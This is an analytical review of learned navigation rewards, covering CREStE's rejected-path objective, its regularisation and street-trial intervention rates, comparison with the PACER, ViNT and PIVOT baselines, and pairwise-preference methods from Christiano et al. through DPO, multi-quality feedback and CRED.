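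### What changes without the logistic curve

Zhang and colleagues justify dropping the logistic curve by noting that it always rises, so a larger difference always means a higher probability. For a single comparison, dropping it doesn't change which of two rewards is better. But the curve also determines how strongly training keeps increasing the difference and how much weight each scene gets relative to the others.

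Without the curve, the update in the worked example is (3, −3) however far ahead the expert is. With the curve and the usual penalty for improbable answers, that update is multiplied by 1 − P, where P is the probability that the expert wins. The multiplier is 50% when the expert and the mixture tie, about 5% when the expert leads by 3, and about 0.25% when it leads by 6. The updates never reach zero, but they soon come mostly from comparisons that the reward still gets wrong.

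The policy can't stop this growth either. With α = 0, it can match the expert's visits, which makes the update zero. But with α = 0.5, the rejected path adds 3 metres of road to the mixture and the expert has none, so the policy would have to drive −6 metres on the road to cancel the difference, which is impossible. Whenever a rejected path covers ground that the expert avoided, training can keep lowering that ground's score without limit, so the objective has no finite maximum.

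Without the Bradley-Terry curve, a very large lead at one dangerous kerb could also hide a mistake at another. Suppose one reward puts the expert ahead by 2 in each of two scenes, and another puts the expert ahead by 6 in one scene but behind by 1 in the other. The total lead is 4 for the first reward and 5 for the second, so the simplified objective favours the second, even though it gets a scene wrong. The total Bradley-Terry penalties are about 0.25 and 1.32, so the full loss favours the first reward, which has the lower penalty and gets both scenes right.

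Rankings between bad paths would also be harder to add. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending the method so that the reward can learn which of two unwanted paths is worse. Suppose the expert's path is better than path A, and A is better than path B. Adding up the differences gives

[J(expert) − J(A)] + [J(A) − J(B)] = J(expert) − J(B)

and path A has disappeared. The sum puts no pressure on training to place A between the other two. With the logistic curve, A doesn't cancel, because the strength of each comparison depends on how well the reward already satisfies it. The extension would probably need the curve back, or some other limit on each difference.

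### Regularisation

Something else must therefore keep the rewards finite. Abbeel and Ng also maximised a plain difference, and they solved this problem by limiting the length of the weight vector to 1. With the update (3, −3), that limit gives weights of about 0.71 for pavement and −0.71 for road, however long training continues.

CREStE relies on regularisation, an extra term in training that penalises some kinds of reward function. Zhang and colleagues refer to gradient regularisation, which acts on how steeply the score changes with the input. They cite *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022), a method for learning to imitate from recorded data without new trials. For a weighted sum, the steepness is the size of the weights. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the weights in the worked example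 settle at 3/λ for pavement and −3/λ for road. The rejected path determines which surface scores lower, and the penalty sets the size of the gap, so the weights are 3 and −3 when λ = 1 and 0.75 and −0.75 when λ = 4.

The paper gives no formula for its penalty. Its June 2025 version mentions a regularisation weight of 1.0 in the text and a "reward smoothness penalty" of 4.0 in the list of training settings, but it is unclear whether these are the same penalty. The form matters because the reward could either grow without limit or be flat. In Phase I, a flat reward satisfies the objective as well as any other once the policy has fully adapted. A penalty on steepness alone would stop the growth but favour a flat reward, while a penalty that pulls the steepness towards a fixed value above zero would prevent both problems. Zhang and colleagues say that regularisation rules out trivial rewards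 and that a larger penalty made the rewards more discriminative, which fits the second form better, although the word "smoothness" fits the first.

The overall size of the reward matters less when the robot drives, because the planner rescales each map to costs between 0 and 1. But rescaling doesn't prevent distortion when the score for one kind of ground falls much further than the rest. Suppose pavement scores 3, grass 1 and road −3. If the planner gives the best score a cost of 0 and the worst a cost of 1, grass has a cost of 0.33. If further training lowers the road's score to −27 without changing the others, the cost of grass drops to 0.07. The robot would still avoid the road, but it would cross grass for a much smaller saving in distance than before.

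Sikchi and colleagues had already replaced the plain difference with a bounded loss, which trains the reward towards a fixed value k on the better path and towards 0 on the worse one. For the expert's path and the rejected path in the worked example, with k = 10, the best scores are about 7.1 for pavement, which appears on both paths, and 0 for road. Longer training does not change these scores. In simulated movement tasks, learners with the bounded loss needed less practice than similar learners that maximised the plain difference. One version of the method was scored on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. For a four-legged robot, it finished at 99 with the bounded loss and 82 with the plain difference, but for a one-legged hopper the scores were 87 and 86. The learners with the bounded loss also had extra, automatically generated rankings, so the loss may not account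 for the whole gap.

CREStE returns to the plain difference without comparing it with the bounded loss or the full Bradley-Terry version. The plain difference may do less harm in this setting because the reward network is small, training stops after 50 passes, and the policy comes from planning on a map rather than from long practice. But without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the system's performance depends on the strength of the penalty.

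## CREStE: results of the street trials

Zhang and colleagues tested CREStE on real streets by counting how often an operator had to take over from the robot. The clearest evidence of what a person's labels add comes from comparing the full system with a version trained without rejected paths. Averaged over five places, that version needed 7.4 interventions per 100 metres, while the full system needed 1.8.

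### How the trials worked

The short trials used routes of about 100 metres at six places in Austin, Texas, including parks, residential streets and a shopping area, with road crossings, narrow paths, trails and obstacles. Two of the places also appear in the three hours of demonstrations, and the other four were new to the system. At five places, each method drove the route twice. At the sixth, each method drove it five times, but the only methods tested there were versions of CREStE with different sensors and image networks.

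The main measure is the intervention rate, the number of takeovers per 100 metres. Operators took over to prevent accidents or when the robot broke ordinary rules, such as staying on the pavement or following crossing markings. The rate excludes takeovers to let a car go first. All the baselines had the same extra module for avoiding obstacles, so many of the interventions probably concerned the robot's choice of terrain rather than collisions.

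This makes the intervention rate a reasonable test of a learned reward, but the rate also depends on the operator's judgement. For example, operators may differ on how close a wheel can get to the kerb before they take over. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the operators knew which version was driving, or whether the person who had marked the rejected paths was one of them.

### With and without rejected paths

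The two versions have the same perception network and the same demonstrations. Only one also learned from the rejected paths.

| Place | In the training data? | Interventions per 100 m, without rejected paths | With rejected paths | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock North | Yes | 9.20 | 4.60 | 50% |
| Woolridge Square | Yes | 6.12 | 0 | 100% |
| Sherlock South | No | 2.41 | 0.86 | 64% |
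| Trader Joes | No | 10.49 | 3.73 | 64% |
| Hemphill Park | No | 8.57 | 0 | 100% |

The intervention rate was lower with rejected paths at all five places. Each version covered about a kilometre, in two 100-metre runs per place, so the rates correspond to roughly 74 interventions without rejected paths and 18 with them, a difference too large to be explained by a few unlucky moments.

The results for single places are less certain. At Sherlock South, the rates correspond to about two interventions for the full system and five for the other version. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the full system nearly a quarter of the time. At Hemphill Park, the rate of zero comes from only two runs, which are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 interventions per 100 metres.

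The full system was also faster, averaging 14 seconds to reach each waypoint, compared with 23 seconds for the version without rejected paths. It reached 97% of its waypoints, compared with 91% for the other version.

Zhang and colleagues report that learning from rejected paths reduced interventions by 70% at seen places and 69% at unseen ones. Calculating the reductions from the average intervention rates in their table gives 70% and 79%, while averaging the percentage reductions gives 75% and 76%. Either way, the table supports a larger effect at unseen places than the reported 69%. The rates and the two reported percentages are the same in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, and the June revision.

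In the conference proceedings abstract, Zhang and colleagues use the 70% figure differently, writing that CREStE beats all existing approaches "with 70% fewer human interventions". The table shows an 83% reduction against the best of those approaches. The 70% probably comes from comparing CREStE with and without rejected paths.

As a check, a second pair of versions gives the reward network a rougher map, taken before the layers that fill in hidden ground and separate objects from one another. The table below shows average rates for all four versions over the same five places.

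| | Without rejected paths | With rejected paths |
|---|---|---|
| Rougher map | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| Full map | 7.4 | 1.8 |

Rejected paths reduced interventions by 61% with the rougher map, and again the rate fell at all five places, so the benefit doesn't depend on one map. Rejected paths also helped more than the better map. The version with only the rejected paths needed 4.2 interventions, while the version with only the better map needed 7.4. However, all four versions use image features learned from DINOv2, so the trials don't show how much rejected paths would help a robot with much weaker perception.

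CREStE also misdescribes this table in its text, reporting 28% more interventions with the rougher map and 41% more when the rejected paths were also missing. By the published rates, interventions more than doubled with the rougher map and were nearly six times as frequent with both changes.

### Comparison with other systems

Zhang and colleagues also tested four existing approaches at the same five places.

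| Method | How it chooses where to drive | Seen places | Unseen places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric only | Avoids obstacles, ignores the type of ground | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| PACER+G | Avoids obstacles and follows a ranking of terrains | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| ViNT | Copies the paths of expert drivers | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| PIVOT | Asks a vision-language model to pick a point in the image | 23.1 | 30.3 |
| CREStE without rejected paths | Reward learned from demonstrations | 7.7 | 7.2 |
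| CREStE | Reward learned from demonstrations and rejected paths | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The rates are again interventions per 100 metres, averaged over places. The geometric planner, PACER+G and ViNT had almost the same rate, which is a poor result for PACER+G and ViNT because the geometric planner has no information about pavements or crossings. CREStE with the rougher map and no rejected paths did no better than these three. With the full map but still no rejected paths, its average rate was about 30% lower than PACER+G's. The rejected paths account for the rest of CREStE's lead.

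Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage. ViNT normally steers towards a photograph of its destination, but the robot had none for new places, so Zhang and colleagues retrained only the part of the model that processes the goal. PIVOT used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had to wait for each answer over a network. These delays hurt it most on narrow pavements, where a small drift was enough to cause a failure. Its result is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

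PACER+G uses pairwise comparisons, though of terrain rather than paths. *PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes an overhead image of the ground and a short list of paired terrain samples. In each pair, the operator prefers the first sample to the second. The network then produces a cost map that fits these preferences. The operator can change the robot's preferences by editing the list, without retraining the network. The "G" stands for the geometric costs that Zhang and colleagues added.

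PACER's preference order for the street trials was pavement, dirt, grass, rocks. It left out roads and crossings, although leaving a crossing was one reason for an operator to take over. PACER can accept a pair that ranks pavement above road, but that would help only where the two look different. Near the Trader Joes shop they looked alike, and PACER got the costs wrong. PACER+G needed 17.9 interventions per 100 metres there, compared with 12.1 for the planner that ignored terrain.

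A ranking of terrains also leaves out how much worse one terrain is than the next. Mao and colleagues trained PACER with evenly spaced costs, so four terrains would have costs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If dirt ranked second and grass third, grass would have twice the cost of dirt even if the operator considered them nearly equal. CREStE can learn uneven gaps between terrains from demonstrations and rejected paths.

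Zhang and colleagues found no public code for PACER and PIVOT, so they wrote their own versions. These may have performed worse than they could have because the team knew its own system better, although one of the four CREStE researchers, Joydeep Biswas, had also worked on PACER.

### The two-kilometre route

The longest trial was a loop in Austin's Mueller district, which does not appear in the training data. CREStE drove 1.9 kilometres with one intervention and reached 99% of its waypoints. PACER+G needed 48 interventions in 1.3 kilometres, or one every 28 metres, and ran out of time after reaching 62% of its waypoints. Zhang and colleagues published the uncut video of CREStE's run, including its one failure, so others can check the count.

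The street trials tested the whole system. Most of PACER+G's failures came from ignoring things like gaps in the kerb or from misjudging the ground in unfamiliar light and weather. Better perception would prevent many of those failures even without rejected paths. The version of CREStE without rejected paths did not drive the loop, so nobody knows how much of the 47-intervention reduction came from the labels.

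In the sensor trials, CREStE needed more interventions when its perception was weaker. Over five runs at the sixth location, the Blanton Museum, the full system needed 0.76 interventions per 100 metres. A version with a single camera and no lidar needed 1.38, and one that also used DINOv2 without adapting it needed 1.69. Sun glare was part of the cause, because it made the camera-only versions judge that good ground extended past its real edge. The rates varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 0.48 to 0.96, so the exact order of the versions is uncertain.

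CREStE's network on the long route also differed slightly from the one on the short routes. Zhang and colleagues had changed how it learned to recognise moving objects, because the new method worked better overall. The long route may also have been easier, since PACER+G's rate there was 3.6 per 100 metres, a third of its average on the short routes.

The paper reports only one run of the loop for each system. If interventions occur at a steady rate, CREStE's one intervention in 1.9 kilometres is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per 100 metres. That is still less than a tenth of PACER+G's rate, so chance can't explain the gap between the two systems. But this is too little data to predict how far CREStE would usually travel without an intervention.

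### Comparisons the trials left out

The trials show that demonstrations with rejected paths work better than demonstrations alone. They don't show whether rejecting paths works better than comparing them, because no baseline in either the March or the June version of the paper learned from pairwise comparisons. To test that, people would have to spend the same two hours choosing the better of two paths, using the same paths and scenes, and the same network would have to be trained on their choices.

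The trials also lacked a version that treated all ten alternatives in each chosen scene as bad, without asking a person to judge them. That version would wrongly penalise harmless paths, but it might still achieve part of the improvement. Comparing it with CREStE would show how much the person's judgement adds beyond having examples of paths the expert didn't take.

The trials don't show whether a second person's labels would have worked as well, or how much the results depend on chance during training. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can behave differently, and repeating a route with the same network doesn't reveal this. Zhang and colleagues don't report training either version more than once.

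Simulation allows more repeat runs. *SidewalkBench* (2026) tested navigation models in scanned copies of real streets, with five runs per method. One model succeeded on 16% of crossings, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so two runs could easily have been misleading. ViNT never reached the goal on straight pavements, curves or crossings, so it may have been a weak baseline for CREStE, although the version in *SidewalkBench* wasn't retrained as it was for the CREStE trials.

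### Later navigation systems

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road system that builds on some of the same ideas as CREStE but uses no rejected paths. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Field AI trained it on about four hours of expert driving in a full-size all-terrain vehicle, with no human labelling. Its reward training works much like Phase I of CREStE.

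Triest and colleagues included a baseline modelled on CREStE. On recorded drives, its plans stayed slightly closer to the expert's than TravSUITE's did, with average distances of 1.30 against 1.39 on one set of recordings and 1.38 against 1.40 on another. This suggests that CREStE's design, with a reward network on top of a separately trained map, also works off-road. The comparison doesn't test the use of rejected paths, because they describe the baseline as learning from demonstrations only.

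TravSUITE does use some negative examples to learn safe speeds. It takes a few patches of ground that the expert never crossed and trains towards a speed of zero there, but nobody checks whether those patches are dangerous. This is close to the untested version of CREStE in which every alternative counts as bad, except that TravSUITE's negative examples affect only the speed limits, not the costs.

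On a snowy course of 1.4 kilometres, TravSUITE needed two interventions, both because of collisions. It had assigned too low a cost to traffic cones, which were absent from its training data. Labelling rejected paths would not have helped, since the recordings contained no cones. The team then added a rule that judges uncertain ground by its worst likely costs, and the vehicle finished with one intervention and no collision. These counts aren't comparable with CREStE's, since TravSUITE's safety operator stepped in only when the vehicle was about to crash or had stopped making progress. The version modelled on CREStE did not drive the course.

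Other recent work on pavement navigation also goes beyond copying demonstrations, but it uses information other than rejected paths. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, argue that models trained only on recordings have trouble reasoning about the consequences of their actions, and they add reinforcement learning so that the robot also learns by trial and error. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) adds corrective behaviour to the driving examples. Its robot needed 4 interventions on a 400-metre route, compared with 11 and 19 for two versions of an earlier system. In *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026), a model sees the path a human operator chose and explains why it was sensible, using only what is visible in the scene. The explanation might mention the kerb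 or the crossing, which the learner would have to guess from the demonstration alone, but the operator still supplies only the good path.

Biswas and the PACER team continued to work with terrain comparisons. In *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025) let the operator rate the strength of each preference from 0 to 1. The system converts this number into a probability and uses the Bradley-Terry model to find the matching gap in cost. For example, a strength of 0.4 becomes a probability of 70% and a gap of about 0.85. In planning tests on aerial maps, the method came closest to the best possible paths in five of seven environments. It avoids PACER's evenly spaced costs, and an operator can adjust it with a few clicks during a mission, whereas CREStE would need new labels and retraining. But the operator still compares types of terrain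 and can't reject a path for leaving a crossing too early.

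## Pairwise comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback

A choice between two paths is the most common label in reward learning, but none of the systems in CREStE's street trials learned from one. The modern method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and agents playing video games on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The aim was to teach tasks that people can recognise but not perform, such as moving a many-jointed body unlike their own. Having a person score everything an agent did would have been impractical, because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience. People judged less than 1% of that experience, and a neural network trained to predict their judgements supplied the reward for the rest.

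### Learning from pairs of clips

The method runs three processes at the same time. A policy acts in the simulation and learns to maximise the reward that a network currently predicts. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's behaviour and asks a person to compare them in pairs. The reward network trains on all the answers collected so far, which changes the reward the policy learns to maximise.

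The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or say that they can't be compared. The program discards pairs that can't be compared and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. The network scores every step, and the Bradley-Terry model uses a clip's total score as its reward. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives the person's answer a lower probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

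People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the right answer is obvious. The plain Bradley-Terry model treats such slips as almost impossible when the rewards are far apart, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.05 + 0.9P. If one clip's reward is 10 higher and the person picks the other, the penalty is about 10 under the plain model. With the change it is about 3, which is also the maximum, so one careless answer can't distort the learned reward very much.

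The clips usually start from different situations, because the method doesn't require resetting the simulation to a chosen state. This makes the answers harder to interpret than a choice between two paths in one scene. A running robot may look better in one clip only because it began that clip upright.

Clip length also affects what people can judge. Comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, and with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. This was still too short for the game Qbert, where clips could be confusing and the player trained on human answers never got past the first level.

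"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In tests with computer-generated answers on the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from each clip's true total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the same tests on Atari games, neither was consistently better.

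### Choosing clips by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. The program drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show, had each network predict the winner of each pair, and kept the pairs where the predictions varied most.

If the three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, they disagree, and an answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three give it 50%, the average is the same but they agree that the choice is close, so the program skips the pair. This helps avoid questions that no passenger could answer reliably, such as whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

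Selecting the pairs that the networks disagreed about most didn't reliably help. Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks it performed worse than choosing pairs at random, and they call it a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, but left that to later work. One possible reason for the poor results is that the three networks tend to disagree most about strange clips, which the trained policy may rarely produce again.

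The result is also a reason not to assume that CREStE's way of choosing scenes, by planning error, works better than random choice.

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. If all the answers came from the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the task. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on and on. As the player's behaviour changed, the network needed new answers about it. CREStE's repeated rounds of labelling have a similar purpose.

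### What the 2017 labels achieved

| Task | Human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 |
| Driving level with other cars in a game | about 1,300 |

Contractors made most of the comparisons for the robot tasks and games. They saw a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per pair, for a total of between half an hour and five hours per task. The researchers made the comparisons for the last three behaviours themselves, and the backflip took them less than an hour. The backflip is the best example of what comparisons offer, because nobody could demonstrate the movement with that body and it was unclear how to write a reward for it.

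With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games were harder, and results ranged from matching the true reward to falling well short of it. Human answers were usually a little less useful than computer-generated ones that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. In the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot, for which human answers worked better because the contractors had been told to prefer clips where it was standing upright, which guided the learning. However, each result with human answers comes from a single run.

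Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. That conclusion holds for a simulator, where behaviour costs almost nothing to produce. A physical robot has to produce its clips in real time, while someone watches it and picks it up when it falls.

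### PEBBLE and language models

Training on a reward that keeps changing wastes experience, because the scores attached to old behaviour go out of date. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient algorithms, which work with a changing reward but learn mainly from fresh experience. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, keeps the old experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward network changes. It also lets the robot explore without any reward before people make their first comparison, so that they see a range of movements instead of two clips of random motion.

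PEBBLE made comparisons more efficient without changing what they mean. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, uses the same formula for predicting choices. It also notes that these methods assume people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model and have no information about people's actual biases, so they may infer the wrong preferences.

Comparisons became much better known through language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. They split each ranking into pairs, trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and then trained the language model to score highly on the reward model. A shared prompt is like a shared scene in navigation, since the answers all respond to the same situation. In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and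 colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model can also learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

These results, from 2017 to 2023, are now the background to work on physical robots. A language model can easily produce thousands of practice answers, but the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used needs too much trial and error for most real robots. Robotics researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each comparison and recorded movement.

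### Comparing one quality at a time

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two recordings for which "which is better?" has no clear answer. In both, a robot arm is moving toast from a tray to a plate. In one, it picks up the toast with its fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two people may choose differently, and one person may choose differently on different days. The Bradley-Terry model treats such disagreement as a sign that the recordings are about equally good, although each is clearly better in one respect.

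Their method lets the person name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or careful placement, and choose the better of two recordings on each. A single reward network takes the name of the quality as input along with the recording, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same. The loss is the sum of the standard Bradley-Terry losses for each quality the person judged.

The policy then learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with their scores on each quality as an extra input. When the robot is working, an operator enters high scores, and the policy produces the behaviour it has learned to associate with them. Nobody has to decide how much extra time better hygiene justifies, but someone has to choose target scores that the policy can reach.

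For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of recordings and gave more than 1,477 judgements, about five per pair, on 41 differently named criteria. Torne and colleagues report that each judgement was about 50% faster than a single overall choice, because the time spent watching the videos was spread across several judgements. A pair with five judgements still takes at least twice as long as a pair with one. The criteria also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, people first judged whether it made each fold at all, and later whether it left wrinkles.

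On four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method, the success rate was on average 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. One of the other methods trained its policy in the same way but learned from single overall choices, so this is good evidence that using separate qualities helped.

The simulation results are more mixed. On a task of putting two objects in the right containers in order, the method succeeded 84% of the time. Learning from overall choices succeeded 73% of the time with the same number of pairs and 79% with the same number of judgements. With only three training runs and a standard error of up to nine points, the method's lead could be due to chance. Another version used the same reward network but averaged the qualities into one score and trained its policy differently. It succeeded only 18% of the time, so how a policy uses the labels can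 matter more than how many qualities they cover.

The clearest benefit appeared in a task with two pegs. The recordings included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy still learned to place a nut quickly on the right peg by combining high scores for speed and for the correct peg. The policies trained on overall choices didn't get faster than the recordings.

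A person comparing two of the delivery robot's paths could say that one is shorter and the other stays closer to the crossing. This would explain the choice better than an overall comparison or a CREStE rejection, neither of which gives a reason. But each judgement would be relative, so the preferred path could still leave the crossing.

### Comparisons in street navigation

Arthur Zhang, Amy Zhang and Joydeep Biswas, three of the four researchers who built CREStE, used comparisons in a later navigation system, *Foresight* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Its model draws a path on the camera image, criticises it in words and draws a better one. It follows instructions such as finding a building entrance, which may require reading a sign or taking a detour.

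To train the reward model, one person ranked five candidate paths in each of 1,150 scenes. Each ranking without ties gives ten pairs, so the model had up to 11,500 pairs to learn from. The candidates came from the system's own planner, so the person judged mistakes the robot was likely to make. CREStE's alternatives may not include these mistakes.

The reward for a path combined the score learned from the rankings (weight 0.8) with closeness to the expert's path (weight 0.2). In tests on recorded scenes, the learned score alone worked poorly, and closeness alone worked somewhat, but much less well than the combination. Zhang, Qi and colleagues suggest that closeness ignores the type of ground and leads to paths that cut corners, while the learned score can favour a path that is acceptable but not the best one for the task.

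This test measured error as distance from the expert's path, so a good path on the other side of a wide pavement would count as a mistake. Even so, the result suggests that comparisons and demonstrations work best together in navigation, as rejections and demonstrations do in CREStE. On real streets and campuses, the full system succeeded in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 15 of 24 before it was trained on the combined reward. These trials are too few to rule out chance, and none used a reward learned from comparisons alone. *Foresight* also has no version that learned from rejected paths, so it doesn't show which kind of label is better.

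### What each label establishes

| | Pairwise comparison | Rejection in CREStE |
|---|---|---|
| Which paths it can cover | Any two | Alternatives to a path that an expert drove |
| Needs a demonstration | No | Yes |
| What it says about one path alone | Nothing | The path is unwanted |
| What it ranks | The winner above the loser | The expert's path above the rejected one |
| Two bad paths | Ranks them | Leaves them unranked |

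Comparisons are most useful when everything the robot does is bad. At the start of the backflip training, the robot could only fall over. Rejecting every clip would not have shown the learner how to improve, but choosing the clip where the robot rotated a little further did. The drawback is that a person always picks a winner, even after the robot has become good, so the answers don't show whether the winning behavior is safe to use.

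A rejection shows that something is wrong with a path, and in CREStE the expert's path shows what would have been right. Rejections are less useful when the right path isn't available. Suppose roadworks block the pavement and the delivery robot can either cross some grass or drive along the edge of the road. The operator has rejected both kinds of path many times, but each rejection only placed one of them below a path on the pavement, so no label records that the grass is better. The reward network will still give the two surfaces different scores, but these depend on which other surfaces they resemble and how often each appeared on a rejected path.

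Zhang and colleagues argue that rejections are more specific feedback than pairwise preferences, because a rejected path differs from the expert's only in where it goes. They also say that, unlike ordinary preference learning, their objective explicitly lowers the reward along paths with unwanted behaviour.

A person can also compare two paths in the same scene, so the argument about shared scenes, though sound, doesn't count against comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did the equivalent when they compared answers to the same prompt.

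The other argument is weaker because training doesn't preserve the judgment that a path is "unwanted." CREStE's objective contains only differences between the expert's return and other returns. Adding 5 to the reward of every cell would add 5 to every return and leave these differences unchanged, so no particular score separates acceptable paths from unacceptable ones. Training treats a rejection as a comparison in which the expert's path is always preferred. When the robot drives, its planner takes the best-scoring of 31 arcs, and the scores alone don't show when all of them are bad.

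Zhang and colleagues accept that comparisons could help, since they suggest an extension that would use preferences to tell two bad paths apart "should the need arise". That need is fairly common on a city street because pavements get blocked.

### Ten marks and 25 pairs

CREStE's labels contain more comparisons than its training uses. In the screenshot of the labelling tool that Zhang and colleagues published, a person has marked five alternative paths as acceptable and five as rejected. If the person applied one standard throughout, every acceptable path is better than every rejected one, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs.

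Ten paths make 45 pairs. The marks rank the 25 pairs that contain one acceptable and one rejected path, and leave 20 unranked, ten between acceptable paths and ten between rejected ones. The 25 rankings come from only ten decisions, so they contain less information than 25 separate answers would, but they take no extra labelling time. The objective uses none of them and instead ranks each of the five rejected paths below the expert's.

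The learned reward can therefore still rank the alternatives in the wrong order. If it scores the expert's path 10, the rejected paths 6 and the acceptable paths 4, all five comparisons that CREStE makes are correct, but the other 25 are wrong. This could happen if the acceptable paths crossed a patch of gravel that no expert drove on, while the rejected ones stayed mainly on pavement before going off a kerb. If the robot later had to avoid an obstacle on the pavement, it might drive off the kerb rather than cross the gravel.

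The Bradley-Terry loss would penalize this mistake by about 2.13 for each pair in which a rejected path scores 2 higher than an acceptable one, or about 53 for all 25 pairs. If training raised the acceptable paths' scores to 9, each would score 3 higher than every rejected path, and the total penalty would drop to about 1.2.

The pairs would even fit CREStE's simpler objective, which has no logistic curve. In a chain from the expert's path to a bad path to a worse one, the middle path cancels out when the differences are added. That doesn't happen here, because acceptable paths only win and rejected paths only lose. The sum of all 25 differences is

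5 × (total return of the acceptable paths) − 5 × (total return of the rejected paths)

Training on this sum would raise the reward on ground the person accepted and lower it on ground the person rejected. Like the present objective, the sum would need regularisation to keep the scores finite. Zhang and colleagues don't report trying it, so it is unknown how much it would improve the robot's driving.

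### When people disagree

One person labelled the paths for CREStE, and one person ranked them for *Foresight*. A company whose robots share pavements with thousands of people would want to know how opinions differ, but pairwise answers have a limit that more data can't remove. Nadis (2026), in *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, reports a proof by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, Constantinos Daskalakis, Gabriele Farina and Sobhan Mohammadpour, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. The proof concerns random utility models, which assume that people choose the option they value most and that these values vary between people and over time. The Bradley-Terry model is one of these models.

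Two-way choices alone provably can't reveal correlations, such as whether people who like one option also tend to like another. Rankings of three options can reveal them if enough people take part.

For example, suppose the delivery robot can drive along a pavement next to the wall, in the middle, or next to the kerb. In one town, half the people worry about traffic and rank the paths wall, middle, kerb. The other half worry about people stepping out of doorways and rank them kerb, middle, wall. In another town, all six possible rankings are equally common.

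| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer wall to middle | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer middle to kerb | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer wall to kerb | 50% | 50% |
| Rank the middle path last | 0% | 33% |

The two-way results are identical, so a Bradley-Terry reward would score all three paths equally in both towns, however many people answered. In the first town, the robot should probably drive in the middle, because that is nobody's last choice. In the second, the choice of path makes no difference. Only the three-way rankings show this difference between the towns. In this example, linking each person's answers to all three pairs would also reveal it, since together they give that person's ranking. But a dataset that pools answers from different people doesn't keep that link.

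Splitting rankings into pairs can also lose information about differences between people. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of up to nine answers, and Zhang, Qi and colleagues collected rankings of five paths, but both trained a single reward on the separate pairs. Only one person ranked the paths in *Foresight*, so there were no differences between people to find. The full rankings would be worth keeping if many people had ranked the paths.

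Each CREStE marking sheet records one person's verdicts on ten paths. If many people marked the same scenes, the sheets would show which paths the same people tend to reject, and whether, for example, people who reject paths near the kerb usually accept those near the wall. A company could then train separate rewards for groups that reject different paths, or look for paths that few people in any group reject.

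## CRED: choosing both the scene and the pair to compare

A scene limits what a comparison can reveal. For example, on a street without grass, no pair of paths can show how much a person minds a robot driving over grass. CRED avoids this limit by creating scenes in simulation and choosing the scene together with the two paths to compare. Tung and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested it on food deliveries through a street network, a robot arm carrying coffee, and Lunar Lander.

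### The information-gain rule

CRED models the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and metres of grass. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights rather than a single estimate. At first, every weight vector of length 1 or less is equally likely. After each answer, the program multiplies each vector's probability by the chance, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a person with those weights would have given that answer. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

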